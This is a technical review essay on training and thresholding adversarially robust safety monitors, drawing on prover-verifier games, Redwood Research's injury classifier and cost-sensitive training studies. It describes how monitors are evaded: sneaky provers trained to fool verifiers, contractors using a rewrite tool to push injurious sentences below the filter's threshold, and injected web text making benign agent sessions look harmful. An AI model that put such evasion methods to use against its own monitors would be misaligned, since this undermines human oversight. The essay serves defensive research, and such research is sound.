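A developer who can't replace an existing classifier can add a detector that rejects attacked inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects inputs close to the decision boundary, because an attacker with a small budget cannot push an input far past it. Given a valid limit on how fast the classifier's outputs can change, the detector is guaranteed to catch every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejects ordinary inputs near the boundary.

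The false-alarm rate can be very high. For one standard CIFAR10 network, a version of the detector that estimates this limit refused 93.6% of unaltered photos. Adversarially training the underlying classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. That training covered every class, so a one-sided guarantee can benefit from ordinary adversarial training, which moves clean inputs away from the boundary.

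### Provers and verifiers

A prover-verifier game trains networks through a one-sided contest. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks on yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct, so the prover helps the verifier when the right answer is "yes" and misleads it when the right answer is "no".

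The requirements for the verifier are just as lopsided. Soundness means that no prover should be able to make it accept a false claim, but completeness requires only that some prover can convince it of a true one. If "yes" means that an action is safe, a violation of soundness is a miss. (Anil and colleagues call it a false positive, because they treat "yes" as the positive answer.) Failing to accept a safe action is a false alarm, and the person or system proposing the action can help prevent it by supplying evidence.

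Anil and colleagues prove that the game works when the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question. The equilibria are then exactly the sound and complete ways of checking. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can settle on the right answer to that question without learning how to check. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims.

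In practice, Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation, which is easier but has weaker guarantees. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could examine only part of the image, so it relied on a message from the prover to locate the sign. They then froze the verifier and either kept improving the prover or optimised the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 against the improved prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover had a precision of 0 in both cases. Both verifiers accepted every true claim.

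In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that solve primary-school maths problems. One model plays both a "helpful" and a "sneaky" prover, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that convince it. In each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, and the provers then train against it.

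The smaller verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with sneaky provers trained separately on three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

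People also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as training went on, even when they had little time. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The main drawback was lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

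Kim and Lee avoid this problem by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. They first train the solver to get the right answer, then freeze it and train the translator to rewrite its solutions, keeping the same answers, so that a smaller verifier can check them. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

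The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the earlier game. Kim and Lee note that their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people could check the results more easily.

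Both language-model experiments relied on maths problems with known answers. Monitor developers would need equally reliable labels for harmful and harmless actions, which are much harder to get when the harm is subtle or delayed.

### What one-sided training leaves open

Training that attacks only harmful examples still needs benign ones. A monitor trained only on disguised harmful cases could get a perfect score by flagging everything, the same collapse that extreme weights can cause. Certificates don't prevent this. Pfrommer and colleagues note that as the threshold moves towards flagging everything, the certified radii become infinite while accuracy on the other class falls to zero. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the false-alarm cost stops the defender from flagging everyone. Kirchner and colleagues give their verifiers equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

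The benign examples may also need the same disguises as the harmful ones, as in *DARWIN*, or the monitor may learn to flag the disguise. Kirchner and colleagues may have run into a similar problem when they tried a reward that put more weight on each prover's role than on persuading the verifier. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier no longer rose steadily from round to round. They suspect that the two provers had quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

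A more basic objection is that some attackers want false alarms. Someone might try to get a competitor's posts removed, or send reviewers so many alerts that they stop paying attention. In the worked example with equal costs, one-sided training puts the threshold at 1.5. An attacker who can raise benign scores by 1 would then increase the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 30.9%. A two-sided defence would set the threshold at 2, where the same attack would raise the rate to 15.9%.

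The one-sided designs offer little help against an attacker who alters benign cases to cause false alarms. Adding material to a harmless file can raise a monotone detector's score but never lower it. Developers of a feature-convex network can choose to protect the benign class instead, but the certificate still covers only one class. The equivalence with a zero-sum game also depends on ordinary users having no strategy of their own. Dritsoula and colleagues warn that a second kind of strategic attacker would change their game significantly. If that attacker could alter benign cases, the false-alarm rate would no longer depend only on the defender's choice.

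This risk depends partly on who can change a benign input. People who send their own prompts to a chatbot have little to gain from getting them blocked. An AI agent that reads web pages and emails is more exposed, because outsiders can add text to them that makes an honest user's session look harmful.

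## The case for symmetric training with a threshold set afterwards

Developers can also leave the costs out of training. On this view, training should only teach the monitor to rank cases from least to most likely to be harmful, and developers should then use the costs to decide where in that ranking it starts to flag. Elkan gave this advice for ordinary classifiers, and its supporters think it still applies when the training data include attacks.

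### One ranking for every cost ratio

Under attack, the best threshold in the worked example for a cost ratio of 99 is about −0.03, which gives 0.12% misses and 51% false alarms. Moving the threshold there from the equal-error value of 1.5 reduces the cost from 3,340 to 317 units per 1,000 cases, a saving of about 90% with no retraining. No other rule based on these scores does better, because a higher score always means a higher chance of harm. For the same reason, the best rule for any other cost ratio is also a threshold on these scores.

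The developer still has to choose the threshold using attacked cases, because the best threshold before the attack, 0.85, costs 882 units once the attack begins. The model's probabilities can also mislead. If the developer had trained it against attackers who also raise benign scores by 1, its probabilities would be based on means of 1 and 3. It would assign a 1% chance of harm to a score of −0.30, and 1.7% to a score of −0.03, the best threshold. It would still rank cases correctly despite these wrong probabilities, so the developer can find the best threshold by trying several on held-out data that reflect the real attack. Elkan recommends the same remedy for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank cases correctly.

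Costs are also easier to change when they are kept outside the model. The widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the threshold with the lowest total cost. Its documentation gives the example of a lender for whom approving a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one.

Costs can even differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. The same model can estimate the probability for both payments. A monitor for a programming agent could likewise use a lower threshold for a command that deletes a production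 database than for one that renames a file.

A change in the base rate does not require retraining either. Elkan proves a formula that amounts to multiplying each case's odds of being harmful by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. If harmful cases fall from half of all traffic to 1%, a case that had a 50% chance of being harmful now has a 1% chance. The formula holds only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same, so it can't correct for a new kind of attack.

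### What a symmetric loss rewards

Developers usually train neural networks with the log loss, which treats misses and false alarms alike but covers every cost ratio at once. Counting errors, by contrast, assumes that the two cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that choosing the most accurate classifier is the same as choosing the one with the lowest cost at a cost ratio of 1.

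To see this, let c be the probability at which the monitor should start to flag, such as 0.01 for a cost ratio of 99. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the average cost per case is

$$R(c) = c\,(1-\pi)\,f(c) + (1-c)\,\pi\,m(c),$$

where π is the base rate, and f(c) and m(c) are the false-alarm and miss rates at that threshold. The average log loss is a weighted total of these costs:

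$$\text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c\,(1-c)}\,dc.$$

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the general form of this result to Schervish's 1989 work. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, so the log loss gives substantial weight to extreme cost ratios. Ratios from 10 to 100 get as much weight as ratios from 1 to 10. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, weights every value of c equally. It therefore puts about five times as much weight on ratios from 1 to 10 as on ratios from 10 to 100.

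This makes symmetric training with the log loss less naive than it looks, but it still trains the model partly for cost ratios that may not matter. The log loss is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it by reporting true probabilities. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) proves that a proper loss is symmetric exactly when its weights on different cost ratios are symmetric too. The log loss therefore gives the same weight to a miss-to-false-alarm cost ratio of 1/99 as to one of 99. A developer who is certain that misses cost more does not need good performance at ratios below 1.

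### Learning and choosing

Elkan's advice rested partly on how older methods learn. A Bayesian classifier builds a separate model of each class, so adding copies of the harmful examples changes only its estimate of the base rate. For decision trees, Elkan proves that class balance has no effect on which feature a tree splits on under one splitting rule, and argues that the effect is usually small under others. There was therefore little reason to build costs into the training data for these methods, since doing so made little difference to them.

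A neural network learns about both classes together, so weighting the loss can change what it learns. In *Misaligned by Design*, the economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx argue that this can make the classifier worse, even by the developer's own standard. They treat a classifier as having two tasks: learning how likely each case is to be harmful, and choosing what to output given that probability. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

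Take a group of cases that the model cannot tell apart, and let q be the share that are harmful. Let p be the model's output for the group, w_h the weight on harmful cases and w_b the weight on benign ones. The expected loss is

$$-\,w_h\,q\,\ln p \;-\; w_b\,(1-q)\,\ln(1-p).$$

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which requires w_h q/p = w_b(1 − q)/(1 − p). The best output is therefore

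$$p^{*} = \frac{w_h\,q}{w_h\,q + w_b\,(1-q)}.$$

The weights multiply the odds of harm by w_h/w_b and don't change the ranking. If q were known exactly for every case, a 99 to 1 weight with a threshold of 50% would flag the same cases as no weights with a threshold of 1%. Any difference between the two methods must come from what the model learns.

Let L(q) be the expected loss when the model gives its best output. Suppose q is 50% and the model learns a feature that splits the group into equal halves, one with 20% harmful cases and the other with 80%. The reward for learning this feature is the drop from L(0.5) to the average of L(0.2) and L(0.8). This drop is 0.193 without weights, but only 0.008 with weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 and average 1. The weighted model's output also changes little, from 99% for the whole group to 96% for the first half and 99.7% for the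 second.

If L were a straight line, the model would gain nothing from dividing the group. The reward for learning therefore depends on how sharply L curves. Autor and colleagues show that its slope is −w_h ln p* + w_b ln(1 − p*). Differentiating once more, and dividing by the result for weights of 1, gives the factor by which weighting changes the reward for learning slightly more about cases at q:

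$$\frac{w_h\,w_b}{w_h\,q + w_b\,(1-q)}.$$

The table shows this factor for a 99 to 1 weight.

| True chance of harm | Best output with weights | Reward for learning, relative to no weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

Weighting reduces the reward for every probability above 1%, and reduces it by more than 80% for those above 10%. Making both weights larger would not help in practice because the developer would have to reduce the learning rate to match, as Autor and colleagues point out.

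A defender of weighting could reply that the loss should behave this way. At a cost ratio of 99, the monitor flags a case whether its chance of harm is 20% or 80%, so telling the two apart doesn't help the developer. Decisions depend on distinctions near 1%, where weighting preserves the reward, and below 1% weighting increases the reward. Autor and colleagues acknowledge the higher reward at extreme probabilities and allow that weighting might give the best incentives where early learning is very easy. Their argument is stronger for hard tasks, in which a model initially gives most cases intermediate probabilities and must move through that range before it can give any case a very low probability of harm.

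The theory does not include an attacker, and it may matter less for monitors than for other classifiers. In many-class experiments with chest X-rays and photos, Autor and colleagues usually got a lower weighted loss by training without weights and converting the outputs afterwards. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found only small effects with two classes, which is how many a monitor has.

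The opposite problem arises when the best ranking depends on the costs. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that if the score is fixed, building a constraint into the classifier gives the same result as setting a threshold later. The results can differ if the developer also uses the constraint to tune the score, for example by changing the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) proves that for some small models, no later threshold can recover the best boundary.

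### The injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came close to testing this approach against human attackers. Their classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to flag the fourth if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted. Training began with 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction, 10% of them injurious. The three rounds of attacks then added more examples:

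- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. They could submit one only if they believed it was injurious and the classifier scored it below 5%.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team added 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had failed to flag.
- Contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed the replacements that would lower the score most.

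Labellers judged about two thirds of these examples to be harmless after all. The classifier therefore also trained on many benign snippets in the same style as the disguised injuries, so the style itself was a weaker sign of injury. The team removed one original snippet for each new example to keep the comparison between rounds fair.

The team chose the final threshold after training, without assigning a cost to a miss. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered story continuations, and looked for the lowest threshold that did not noticeably reduce quality. They required 95% confidence that people would prefer the filtered version at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The resulting thresholds were near 0.2%, compared with the 5% used to collect attacks. The table gives the results on ordinary snippets.

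| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets flagged | Filtered version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The classifier that had never trained on the attacks did about as well as the others, although two or three misses are too few to rank them. The low miss rate on ordinary text therefore came mainly from the threshold. Adversarial training left the ordinary error rates essentially unchanged but made the classifier harder to attack. In a test where contractors had to get below the final threshold rather than 5%, the average time they needed to fool it roughly doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool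 and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

The training was not perfectly symmetric. Ziegler and colleagues counted snippets as injurious when labellers were unsure, and repeated injurious snippets up to five times to make the classes more equal in size. They also designed several losses that put more emphasis on catching injuries and on score changes near the threshold. The ordinary log loss gives the same reward for raising an injurious snippet's score from 50% to 100% as from 1% to 2%, even though only the second change matters if the threshold is 2%. Classifiers trained with the new losses behaved much like those trained with the log loss. This fits the case for setting the threshold afterwards, but the team did not collect rigorous data on it.

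The team could use such a low threshold because false alarms did little harm when the story generator could replace a rejected sentence, up to a limit of 100 attempts. In use, the filter rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, more than one would expect from its false-alarm rate, because some prompts led to one rejection after another. The generator therefore wrote about two to two and a half sentences for each one accepted, which used extra computing power but had almost no effect on the quality of the stories. A monitor that screens people's requests cannot replace a rejected request with another from the same user.

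Adversarial training also left serious gaps. Ziegler's more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022, posted as dmz), reported that at a threshold of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set, although most of them were injurious. The classifier had learned little about how these rewrites disguised injuries, and a very low threshold had made up for this. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the team's own attacks.

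After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the final threshold. To catch it, the team would have had to lower the threshold again, which would also have flagged every harmless sentence that scored above 0.10%.

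## Whether a later threshold can recover what training lost

Moving the threshold after training doesn't change how the model ranks cases. If training with costs would have ranked fewer benign cases above the best-disguised harmful ones, a later threshold can't recover that improvement. Supporters of cost-sensitive training expect it to improve the ranking in this way. Autor and colleagues argue that costs in the loss can make a model learn less, which would leave it with a worse ranking. Experiments support both sides, but they test different things.

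### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose training could produce either of two models. Both give benign cases normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A gives harmful cases a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so most of them score very high but a few score no higher than benign cases. Model B gives harmful cases a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly all of them score moderately high.

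With thresholds that equalise the two error rates, A misclassifies 6.7% of each class and B misclassifies 9.1%. If the classes are the same size, A also has the lower log loss, about 0.17 against 0.22. A therefore scores better under symmetric training. The table shows how many benign cases each model flags when its threshold is set for a given miss rate.

| Miss rate | Benign cases A flags | Benign cases B flags |
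|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 32% |

The two ROC curves cross at a miss rate of 4.8%, with A better above that rate and B better below it. To catch all but 0.1% of harmful cases, A's threshold has to fall to −1.68, which is lower than almost every benign score, while B's only has to fall to 0.45.

A more complicated rule than a single threshold would hardly help A. Scores near −1.5 are the least likely to come from harmful cases, and scores far below that are slightly more likely to. The best rule therefore passes only scores in a narrow band around −1.5, and it still flags 94% of benign cases.

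Comparing costs leads to the same conclusion. If half of all cases are harmful and the two errors cost the same, A's lowest possible cost is 62 units per 1,000 cases and B's is 85. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, B's lowest cost is 205 units. A's is 500, which it reaches by flagging everything, because even the cases it scores as least suspicious have a 1.7% chance of being harmful. Log loss weighted 99 to 1 would be about 0.018 for B and 0.029 for A, so training with costs would pick the right model here.

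The example assumes the developer gets one model or the other. A network with enough capacity and data could learn both kinds of evidence and combine them into a score at least as good as either alone. So what real networks learn under attack determines whether symmetric training loses anything.

### Experiments with costs in training

Zhang and Evans compared their cost-sensitive training with robust training that treated all errors as equally costly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, and by up to 2 levels out of 255 for CIFAR10 photos. The table gives the share of relevant test images for which Zhang and Evans could not rule out a costly mistake.

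| Costly mistake | Robust training without costs | Robust training with costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 4 as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Misreading an 8 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Misreading any odd digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Labelling a frog as a bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| Mislabelling a dog | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Labelling an animal as a vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| Labelling a vehicle as an animal | 12.1% | 8.0% |

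In Zhang and Evans's digit tests, the reductions ranged from 30% to 90% and were usually largest when only a few confusions mattered. A monitor's task is more like the test in which half of the 90 possible confusions mattered, because one of a monitor's two possible errors matters. The reduction in that test was about 30%. The tests with animals and vehicles also resemble a monitor's task, because only one direction of error between two groups counted. The reductions there were 56% and 34%.

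Most of the protection came from robust training itself. In a test based on the cheque forger, a network with no robust training had a certified cost of 85.2, the highest possible. Robust training without costs lowered it to 1.98, and adding the costs lowered it to 0.92.

The baseline also minimised only a bound on the loss under attack, without the new objective's separate, tuned term for ordinary accuracy. This may explain why the networks trained with costs had lower ordinary error rates on CIFAR10, between 24.8% and 31.6% compared with 31.8% for the baseline. Some of the gain in robustness may also have come from the tuning.

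Xin and colleagues' experiments allow a better comparison because they added costs to existing methods and changed little else. Their method certifies a photo by classifying many noisy copies of it. For one vulnerable class of CIFAR10 photos, adversarial training without costs certified 27.1%. Giving that class more weight raised the figure to 53.5% and lowered overall accuracy only from 66.9% to 66.1%. Their more elaborate loss certified 54.8%, so simple weights gave nearly all of the improvement. Weights probably worked here because a network that gets a third of photos wrong is far from fitting every training example perfectly.

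One of their tests had only two classes, benign and malignant skin lesions, and set the cost of a missed malignancy at ten times that of a false alarm.

| Training method | Malignant lesions certified | Malignant lesions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without costs | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra weight | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| Xin and colleagues' loss | 34.4% | 41.3% |

The new loss did much better than the alternatives, but it still missed 59% of malignant lesions, which is hard to reconcile with a cost ratio of ten.

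### The threshold that the baselines never got

The high miss rate may come from the voting threshold. All of these classifiers chose the label with the most votes, so with two classes they flagged a lesion only if more than half of its noisy copies were classified as malignant. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the decision rule is to flag any lesion with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being malignant. Xin and colleagues didn't apply such a cutoff to their own classifier or to the others.

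The cutoff matters for the certificates as well. Let p be the share of noisy copies that look malignant, τ the share needed to flag the lesion, and σ the size of the noise. With two classes, the certified radius is

$$\sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. The main tests used a σ of 0.5 and required a radius above 0.5. With a majority vote, a malignant lesion needs 84% of the votes to qualify. With a cutoff of 1 in 11, it needs only 37%. Vote shares are not calibrated probabilities, so a developer would have to choose the cutoff on held-out images, and a lower one would flag more benign lesions. But the change is large enough that the ranking of the methods could be different once each had a suitable cutoff.

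Zhang and Evans also used the highest-scoring label for every network. They could have tested a later adjustment without retraining. Suppose the baseline network answered 4 whenever 9 won by less than some amount b. Their certificate gives a lower limit, J, on the score for 4 minus the score for 9 under attack. A 4 would then be safe whenever J was above −b, whereas the original rule requires J to be above zero.

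Moving the threshold to favor 4s would make the baseline read some real 9s as 4s. The baseline failed to certify about 99 of the 982 test 4s, and the network trained with costs failed on about 10, so the baseline would have to certify about 89 more to match it. The baseline's ordinary error was 3.39%, so it could make about 61 more mistakes among the 10,000 test digits before reaching the 4% limit that Zhang and Evans used to choose their models. Their results don't show whether it could have certified the additional 4s within that limit.

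Shen and colleagues report that their cost-sensitive adversarial training made classifiers much more accurate on protected classes under attack and barely changed average accuracy on unaltered images. They too define a classifier's answer as its highest-scoring label.

The same gap exists in research without attackers. Chen and colleagues trained networks on examples altered to cross the costly boundary, then tested them on unaltered images. The table compares the networks' total or average cost with that of two earlier methods, one that penalizes costly mistakes and one that trains the network to predict costs.

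| Test | No costs | Penalty | Predicted costs | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, average cost × 100 | 5.49 | 5.07 | 5.12 | 4.20 |
| Handwritten digits, average cost × 100 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Pills, large network, total cost | 36 | 31 | 29 | 18 |
| Pills, small network, total cost | 434 | 381 | 414 | 345 |

Accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR10 it fell from 95.70% to 95.54%. The large network's halved cost for pills is based on very few mistakes. On about 2,800 test images, the baseline made three high-cost errors and the new method made one. The small network made many more errors, so its 20% reduction is better evidence that the method works.

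Chen and colleagues list three established approaches, one of which is to apply costs when choosing a label. They note that this approach can be combined with any training method but works less well when a network is overconfident. They did not include it in their comparisons, though a short calibration step might have made it competitive.

### Experiments with costs applied afterwards

*Misaligned by Design* compares applying class weights during training with applying them afterwards. For each task, Autor and colleagues gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one set of networks with those weights and another without, then used the weights to adjust the second set's probabilities. Each result is an average of five training runs, and a positive number means that applying the weights afterwards worked better.

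| Class with the extra weight | Improvement in weighted loss | Improvement in final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats in CIFAR10 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees in CIFAR-100 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

The weighted loss measures how good the probabilities are, while the final column counts correct labels, weighted by class. A better probability often leaves the label unchanged. This is clearest for cats, where the loss fell from 0.033 to 0.024 but both methods scored about 99% on final decisions.

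Pneumonia provides the strongest evidence for applying costs later, since both measures improved. However, only about 0.3% of the X-rays showed it, or roughly 55 in the test set. With a weight of 99, a few of these images can noticeably change the result. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that single images of a rare class heavily affect their measure of final decisions.

Their experiments do show that costs have to be included at some stage. When they did not convert the unweighted probabilities, the results were worse than with weighted training. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that including costs matters more than whether this happens during training or at the decision.

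Of the researchers covered here, only Hartnett and colleagues applied costs to networks that had already been adversarially trained. The table covers their photo test, in which missing a sensitive class cost 200 units. It compares choosing the most probable label with choosing the one with the lowest expected cost.

| Attack | Average cost, most probable label | Average cost, cheapest label | Accuracy, most probable label | Accuracy, cheapest label |
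|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 2.38 | 68.3% | 61.2% |
| Aimed at costly labels | 8.45 | 2.98 | 56.9% | 41.0% |
| Maxi-min | 13.94 | 3.50 | 60.1% | 49.2% |

Changing the decision rule, which requires no training, cut the cost by 65% under the targeted attack and 75% under the maxi-min attack. But giving every photo the same sensitive label would cost only about 4.7 units on average, less than the network's cost under either attack before the change. Much of the saving therefore came from avoiding a rule that was very badly suited to the costs. The study did not include a network trained with costs, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

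### Why the results are compatible

The table shows what each study tested.

| Study | Tested under attack | Trained with costs | Applied costs after symmetric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Evans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Misaligned by Design* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

No study in the table compares training with costs against a later threshold under attack. The studies with an attacker show that training with costs beats ignoring costs, which supporters of a later threshold would expect too. The study that compares the two approaches has no attacker.

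An attacker could change the answer, because costs then determine which attacks the network has to withstand as well as how much each example counts. If Zhang and Evans are right about capacity, a network that can ignore attacks on benign cases may learn better scores. The learning-incentive theory does not cover this benefit, so cost weights could hurt in ordinary training and still help in adversarial training.

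In theory, the effect of weighting also depends on how likely a case is to be harmful. Autor and colleagues note that a 99 to 1 weight reduces the reward for learning about intermediate probabilities of harm but increases it for extreme ones. Adversarial training produces many intermediate cases, because attacks push inputs towards the boundary, but a strict monitor makes its hardest decisions at the low extreme. In model B, if half of the training cases are harmful, a 0.1% limit on misses puts the threshold at a 1.8% chance of harm, where weighting reduces the reward by about 30%. If only 1% of the training cases are harmful, the same threshold is at about 0.02%, where weighting almost doubles the reward. The effect of weights on a monitor may therefore depend on how rare harm is in its training data.

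*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (2021) comes close to combining the two approaches, though it corrects for class size rather than the cost of errors. It adversarially trains networks on classes of very different sizes, adds margins for the classes during training, and shifts the decision boundary afterwards. It reports that correcting the imbalance at either stage can greatly improve accuracy on unaltered photos.

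For text, the closest evidence is still Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier, which changed little when the loss emphasized misses more.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train two monitors on the same data, with the same network design and the same limits on the attacker. One would use ordinary adversarial training and the other would put costs in the loss. The experimenter would then:

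1. Give both methods the same budget for tuning, including several cost weights for the second, and repeat each training run several times.
2. Attack each finished monitor separately, since attacks designed for one may not work on the other.
3. Use held-out attacked cases to set each monitor's threshold for the same low miss rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.
4. Check the miss rates on fresh attacked cases and compare how many benign cases each monitor flags.

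A third monitor, trained with attacks on harmful cases only, would help the experimenter tell whether any improvement came from the cost weights or from dropping the attacks on benign cases.

The attacks in the second step should push each harmful case's score as low as possible, so that the experimenter can draw the whole ROC curve from one set of attacks. An attack that stops as soon as the score falls below one threshold makes the monitor look stronger than it is at lower thresholds.

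The test would need many attacked cases. With 10,000 cases and a miss rate of 1%, chance variation in the threshold would typically move model A's false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points either way, and model B's by about half a point. The test could then detect the difference between A and B, but not a difference of a point or two. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on about ten of the 10,000 cases, so the test would need perhaps ten times as many attacked cases.

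If both monitors flagged about the same share of benign cases at every low miss rate, training with costs would only have moved the threshold, and developers would not need to retrain whenever costs change. If the monitor trained with costs flagged clearly fewer benign cases, as B does compared with A, its training would have improved how it ranks cases at those miss rates. If it flagged more, the result would extend the findings of Autor and colleagues to adversarial training.

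A first version of this experiment would be easy to run because Zhang and Evans have published their code, as have Xin and colleagues. A researcher could retrain their networks, adjust the baselines' decision rules and see how much of the reported advantage remains.

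## Which error costs more once a monitor is deployed

Even the better of the two models in the last section had to flag 20% of benign cases to miss only 1% of harmful ones, and 32% to miss only 0.1%. Those rates are reasonable only if safety oversight can tolerate a great many false alarms. The total cost of errors depends on how bad each kind is and how often it can happen. The usual argument for tolerating false alarms starts from the cost ratio, since letting a catastrophe through is much worse than annoying a user. About frequency, the worked example has mostly assumed that half of all cases are harmful, which is true for few real monitors.

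### When harm is rare

Take the original monitor with no attacker, so that benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 4. Keep the cost ratio at 99, but let only 1 case in 1,000 be harmful. The cutoff is still a 1% chance of harm, but the best threshold rises from 0.85 to

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{999}{99} \approx 2.58.$$

At this threshold the monitor misses 7.8% of harmful cases and flags 0.5% of benign ones. This reverses the earlier asymmetry. The miss rate is now about 16 times the false-alarm rate, although each miss still counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

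Benign cases outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so a miss must cost 999 times as much as a false alarm to offset the rarity of harmful cases. At that ratio, the best threshold is again 2, and the two error rates are equal. The old threshold of 0.85 would be best only if a miss cost about 99,000 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the results per million cases at a cost ratio of 99, with costs in units of one false alarm.

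| Threshold | False alarms | Harmful cases missed | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 197,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 197,000 |
| 2 | 23,000 | 23 | 4% | 25,000 |
| 2.58 | 5,000 | 78 | 16% | 12,600 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1,000 | – | 99,000 |

Keeping the threshold at 0.85 would cost a developer twice as much as having no monitor. At 0.85, the monitor catches 77 more harmful cases than at 2.58 but raises 192,000 more false alarms, or about 2,500 for each extra case caught.

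### The weights behind the Gemini probes

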